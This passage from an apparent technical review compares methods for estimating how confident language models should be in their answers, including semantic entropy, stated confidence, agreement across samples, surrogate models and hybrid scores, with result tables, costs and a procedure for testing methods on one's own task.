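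Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT models. On TriviaQA, the largest model's answers had 3.9 different meanings on average for questions it got wrong, compared with 1.9 for those it got right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings had 0.79. The difference was larger on CoQA, where the model answers from a given passage (0.77 versus 0.66).

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test of six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The discrete form of semantic entropy did about as well as the original.

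They also applied the discrete form to GPT-4, which did not provide token probabilities at the time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, from which the researchers extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. A language model wrote six questions for each claim, GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over the questions. In this small test, this measure of agreement separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

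Results on other data can be much weaker. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark and 0.579 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT. A combination of 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.825 in its best run.

### Repeated errors and lost variation

If all ten answers had been Corinth, agreement would be 1.0, and semantic entropy and degree uncertainty would be 0. The model would look completely certain of a wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only "confabulations", errors that change from one sample to the next, and does not catch errors a model has learned from its training data.

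Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these repeated errors are. They counted an error as repeated if 15 samples and the model's temperature-zero answer all had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Checking agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

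Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied across samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors, which is around or below chance. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, because a repeated error has nearly zero entropy and a correct answer cannot score much lower. Token probabilities also became less reliable on repeated errors, which is a more informative result.

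Different models rarely repeat the same error. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues used this by training a small classifier on the internal states of a second model as it read the first model's answer. The method doesn't need access to the first model's internal states, but the classifier needs answers labeled right or wrong.

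Other studies confirm that models often repeat the same error, although the rate depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), which proposes training models to vary their answers more, reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that all samples agreed on were wrong.

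Part of the cause may be the training that makes models follow instructions and match people's preferences. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, even when they were grouped strictly by word overlap. In a separate comparison, the share of such questions rose from 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% after this training. The effect was much smaller in other models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

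Low temperature also removes variation. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so every question appears certain and the score is uninformative. Very high temperatures make the answers less accurate, and Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. Users can't adjust the temperature of some models, but doing so might not help much, since Liu found complete agreement on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5.

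### Questions with several good answers

Answers can also vary when the model knows the subject well. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, ten samples may include five different animals, all correct. Answers can vary because the question is ambiguous, too. Lin and colleagues give the example of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

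*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem. Preslav Nakov co-authored both this paper and the survey. The team wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They tested 16 methods on four open models and GPT-4.1. The score below shows how much accuracy improves as a user discards the least certain answers, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

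| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Degree | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Semantic entropy (original form) | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every method did worse when questions were vague or had several correct answers. Stated confidence did slightly better than the agreement measures on questions with one correct answer, but its score fell by more than half on questions with several. Switching back to stated confidence therefore doesn't solve the problem for open questions.

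The variation in sampled answers may not reveal that a question is vague, because a model may interpret it the same way every time. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes listing the plausible readings of a question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" and measuring their spread without generating any answers. A system could then ask the user what they meant.

### Errors in grouping by meaning

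All the meaning-based measures depend on a model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. The errors often involve answers that differ in detail. For example, when asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Farquhar and colleagues' method treated these as different in meaning and wrongly flagged the answer.

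In the Zeus example, suppose two of the six Olympia answers said only "a city in Greece". "Olympia" implies "a city in Greece" but not the reverse, so a strict two-way test would create a fourth group and raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test that required entailment in only one direction and no contradiction. But "Corinth" and "Athens" also imply "a city in Greece". Their procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, so if "a city in Greece" came first, the ten answers could all end up in one group, with an entropy of 0.

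*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) addresses this problem with answers such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". It records in a graph which answers imply, are compatible with or exclude each other, rather than classifying every pair as the same or different.

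## Choosing and combining methods: accuracy, cost and assumptions

Stated confidence and agreement go wrong on different questions, so a user can choose between them or combine them. Geng and colleagues summarise the options briefly, without figures. Stated confidence is easy to get, but they note a mismatch. Agreement takes a lot of computation but works on various tasks. A surrogate model lets a user apply white-box methods to a model whose internals are hidden, but this assumes that the two models' parameters are roughly alike, which they say needs more testing. In the survey's Venn diagram, agreement overlaps with each of the other two approaches because it can improve both, and all three overlap in the centre.

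### What each method costs

Stated confidence adds only a few words to an answer that the user needs anyway. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists it as taking one run of the model, and agreement among $k$ samples as taking $k$ runs.

Comparing the samples takes extra computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so an entailment model that checks every pair in both directions runs 90 times. Comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer checks, and multiple-choice answers need no entailment model. Long texts take the most computation. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT test averaged eight sentences, and checking eight sentences against 20 samples by prompting a language model takes 160 more calls.

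| Method | Answers from the main model | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | None |
| Surrogate model | 1 | 1 run of a second model |
| Agreement among ten short answers | 10 | Up to 90 runs of a small entailment model |
| SelfCheckGPT by prompt, 20 samples | 21 | 160 calls to a language model |
| SelfCheckGPT by prompt, 4 samples | 5 | 32 calls to a language model |

Manakul and colleagues suggest that the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT may be the most practical, because it uses a small classifier to make the comparisons. Their results also support using fewer samples. Reducing the number of samples from 20 to four lowered the prompt version's correlation with human labels only from 78.3 to 76.5, still above the entailment version's 74.1 with 20 samples.

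Sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, because every sample includes a new chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

### One stated confidence or several answers

Two studies cited in the survey seem to disagree about whether sampling is worth the extra computation. Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-3.5 using five datasets, including the arithmetic set GSM8K, which the last column below leaves out.

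| Method | Answers | ECE | AUROC | AUROC without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence | 1 | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.56 |
| Several guesses, stated confidence | 1 | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.67 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, agreement | 5 | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.68 |

Agreement between answers was clearly better than the confidence stated after step-by-step reasoning. It also did better than the prompt that asks for several guesses, but almost entirely because of arithmetic, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.927 and the prompt had 0.585.

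The several-guesses prompt had a slightly lower calibration error than agreement, but this result is uncertain because an appendix table in the same paper gives the prompt's average ECE as 0.246 instead of 0.178, with much higher errors on GSM8K and on questions about dates. The prompt can also reduce accuracy too much to justify better calibration. GPT-3.5 solved 22.8% of the GSM8K problems when it had to list several guesses, compared with 80.3% when it reasoned step by step.

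Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. They estimated those probabilities, which they called "label probability", without white-box access, by sampling ten answers and taking the share with the most common meaning. Their study therefore also compares stated confidence with agreement. Across five models and three question sets, a single stated percentage had a lower ECE than agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the highest of four stated percentages did in 14. The exceptions for the single percentage were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and Claude 2 on SciQ.

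The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiong and colleagues favor agreement mainly because it separates right answers from wrong ones, while Tian and colleagues favor stated confidence mainly because it has lower calibration error. When Tian and colleagues measured accuracy among the more confident answers, a single stated percentage did better in eight combinations and agreement did better in seven. Part of that difference may come from the answers, since the most common of ten answers can be more accurate than a single one.

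The questions also differed. A model that makes an arithmetic mistake will often make a different one next time, so its wrong answers disagree. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, which a model may repeat every time. ChatGPT's agreement score had an ECE of 0.451 on TruthfulQA, against 0.140 on TriviaQA. Prompts matter as well. In Xiong and colleagues' weakest baseline, the model stated its confidence after step-by-step reasoning, which often produces values near 100%.

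OpenAI measured stated confidence and agreement between answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Accuracy rose with stated confidence and with how often a model repeated an answer, but stated confidence was far from calibrated. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Agreement can therefore be well calibrated on factual questions too, at least when the model's wrong guesses vary.

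### Combining stated confidence and agreement

Suppose a model answers a question five times and states its confidence each time: A (90%), A (80%), B (90%), A (85%) and C (60%). Simple agreement gives A a score of 3/5 = 0.60. Xiong and colleagues also tried weighting each answer $\hat{Y}_i$ by its stated confidence $C_i$. For an answer $\tilde{Y}$, the score is

$$C_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i} = \frac{90+80+85}{90+80+90+85+60} \approx 0.63$$

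The change is small, but it can help rank questions that have the same agreement score, which is common because five samples allow only a few scores. However, the formula uses only the relative sizes of the stated percentages. If all five answers were A, the score would be 1.0 whether the model stated 95% each time or 20%. Weighting therefore cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every sample, even if it states low confidence each time.

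Their other method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order of the guesses and ignores the percentages. The user asks the model several times for a ranked list of guesses. A program then looks for the probabilities that best fit the order of answers in these lists. If A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.3, A should come before B in 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, of the lists. The idea is that a model may correctly rank A above B even when its percentages for both are too high.

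Xiong and colleagues compared the three scores on GPT-4, with five samples per question and six datasets:

| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.120 | 0.669 |
| Confidence-weighted agreement | 0.115 | 0.669 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 |

The paper gives 0.148 as the average ECE for weighting, but the six results in that row average 0.115. The appendix lists 0.148 as this method's average on GPT-3.5, so the figure may be a copying error. With the corrected average, weighting is slightly better calibrated than agreement alone, rather than worse.

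Pair-Rank cut the calibration error by more than 40%, but none of the methods was much better at finding wrong answers. Agreement and weighting had the same average AUROC, but their scores differed widely on individual tasks. On GSM8K, weighting lowered AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than guessing, while on business ethics it raised AUROC from 0.563 to 0.844. On GPT-3.5, weighting slightly improved both ECE, from 0.187 to 0.148, and AUROC, from 0.730 to 0.745.

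Xiong and colleagues recommend Pair-Rank when the exact probability matters and weighting when the aim is to detect errors. Their GPT-4 results support the advice on Pair-Rank better than the advice on weighting, because Pair-Rank also had the highest average AUROC.

### Borrowing confidence from a second model

In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) took answers from GPT-4 and confidence from Llama 2, an open model with visible token probabilities. Both models answered the same multiple-choice question, and the score for GPT-4's answer was the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own answer. Because this was done even if the two models chose different options, the score is in effect an estimate of how hard the question is.

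They also mixed this score $C_S$ with GPT-4's stated confidence $C_M$:

$$C = (1-\alpha)\,C_M + \alpha\,C_S$$

The table shows averages over 12 datasets. Selective accuracy is the average accuracy as a user keeps a growing share of the answers, starting with the most confident. Random confidence scores would give 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy.

| Confidence score for GPT-4 | Selective accuracy | AUROC |
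|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Stated confidence and Llama 2 | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| Stated confidence and agreement (Xiong and colleagues' hybrid) | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| All three | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The survey's text says that Shrivastava and colleagues combined stated confidence, a surrogate model and agreement among sampled answers, but its summary table lists only the first two. The table describes their basic mixture, and the text describes the version with the best result, which adds agreement. When each was added to stated confidence alone, the surrogate gave higher selective accuracy and sampling gave a higher AUROC. The surrogate was cheaper because sampling required five answers from GPT-4.

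Much of the gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all the datasets and stated 0.9 for half of the questions. With $\alpha = 0.001$, Llama 2's probability had almost no effect on the score except to order questions on which GPT-4 had stated the same confidence. Selective accuracy still rose to 83.0%, close to the best mixture's 83.4%.

The survey's assumption about similar parameters is stricter than these results require. A surrogate's usefulness seems to depend on whether the two models find the same questions hard. GPT-4's right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39 with those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was the better surrogate, and 0.19 with those of the 13-billion version. But even the smaller model, which got only 47.2% of the questions right, did about as well as GPT-4's stated confidence or better.

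A second model did much worse in the SelfCheckGPT study. Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA's token probabilities to look for inaccurate sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. The least likely token in each sentence gave an AUC-PR of 74.0, barely above the 73.0 from guessing and far below the 87.5 from GPT-3's own probabilities. The entropy of LLaMA's next-token probabilities did better, at 80.9. The researchers think that models have different writing styles, so one model may give a low probability to another's ordinary wording. This problem did not arise in the multiple-choice test, because Llama 2 answered the questions itself rather than scoring GPT-4's prose. Good results on multiple-choice questions are therefore weak evidence that a surrogate will work on long text.

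A second model can help even if it does not reveal its probabilities. When Shrivastava and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's stated confidence with GPT-4's, GPT-3.5's selective accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe work by Xue and colleagues, who compared a model's answer with a second model's and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. A second model can also expose some errors that the first repeats in every sample, but not errors that both models share.

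### Comparisons on newer models

The survey calls for a broad benchmark and cites *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software framework that puts many confidence methods behind one interface. Preslav Nakov, a co-author of the survey, helped Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues turn the framework into a benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024).

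Wang and Zhang benchmarked only black-box methods, running 24 of them on GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. No method was always best, but hybrids and methods that make the model compare several possible answers did well in most conditions. On multiple-choice questions, methods that used the list of options had an advantage.

DiNCo, a hybrid method, can reduce overconfidence by comparing answers. The user asks for the model's confidence in each of several conflicting answers. Suppose the stated confidences are 80% for Olympia, 70% for Corinth and 50% for Athens. At most one answer can be right, but the total is 200%, so DiNCo divides by the total, which lowers Olympia's confidence to 40%. (An entailment model reduces the weight of rivals that overlap or do not really conflict.) DiNCo then averages the result with the agreement between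 sampled answers. If 60% of the samples were Olympia, the final score would be 50%.

Del and colleagues tested a simpler hybrid on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. They averaged the share of samples that gave the most common answer with the mean stated confidence of those samples. In the five-answer example, this gives (0.60 + 0.85)/2 ≈ 0.73. Unlike Xiong and colleagues' weighting, this average still depends on stated confidence when all the answers agree. The table shows average AUROC.

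| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence and agreement across two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals counted. With two samples, agreement alone is weak because it gives only two possible scores, match or no match, and stated confidence adds finer distinctions.

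In Del and colleagues' results for science and the humanities, one stated confidence did about as well on average as agreement among five samples, with a fifth of the computation. In Xiong and colleagues' earlier test of GPT-3.5, agreement among five samples did much better than one confidence stated after reasoning. On law questions, however, Del and colleagues found that eight samples gave an AUROC of 0.668 for agreement and 0.594 for stated confidence. They did not measure calibration, so a score of 0.73 from their hybrid does not mean a 73% chance of being right.

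### Matching the method to the purpose

Some users only need to know which answers to check first. If a team has 1,000 answers and time to check 100, it needs to find the 100 most doubtful ones, and the exact scores don't matter. AUROC is a suitable measure for this ranking task. For questions with one correct answer, combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples is a good starting point, and it works even with models as restricted as GPT-6 Astra. For long texts, SelfCheckGPT with a few samples can identify individual doubtful sentences. Questions with several correct answers need more caution because both signals become less reliable.

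Other users need a probability. Suppose a wrong answer costs a team \$50 and checking an answer costs \$5. Checking pays off when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the team should check every answer with less than 90% confidence. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated. If answers marked 90% are right only 70% of the time, each unchecked one costs the team \$15 on average instead of \$5. Pair-Rank had the lowest calibration error in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, but users can also correct another method's scores.

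That correction is a reason to compare methods on ranking first, even when the goal is a probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) rescaled a model's confidence using 1,000 questions kept out of the main experiment. Rescaling reduced ECE but left AUROC unchanged, because it kept the answers in the same order.

Since no method wins everywhere, the choice needs a test on questions from the user's own task:

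1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the real ones in difficulty and form, and divide them into two sets.
2. Run each candidate method on the first set. Compare accuracy as well as AUROC, because some prompts make the answers worse.
3. If the task needs probabilities, use the first set to learn how the chosen method's scores correspond to accuracy.
4. Measure AUROC, ECE and the Brier score on the second set, which played no part in the choice or the rescaling.

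Small test sets give only rough results. If 80 of 100 answers with similar confidence are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. A few dozen questions may reveal severe overconfidence, but they cannot show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% or 80% of the time. The results also apply only to the model and prompt tested, so changing either requires a new test.
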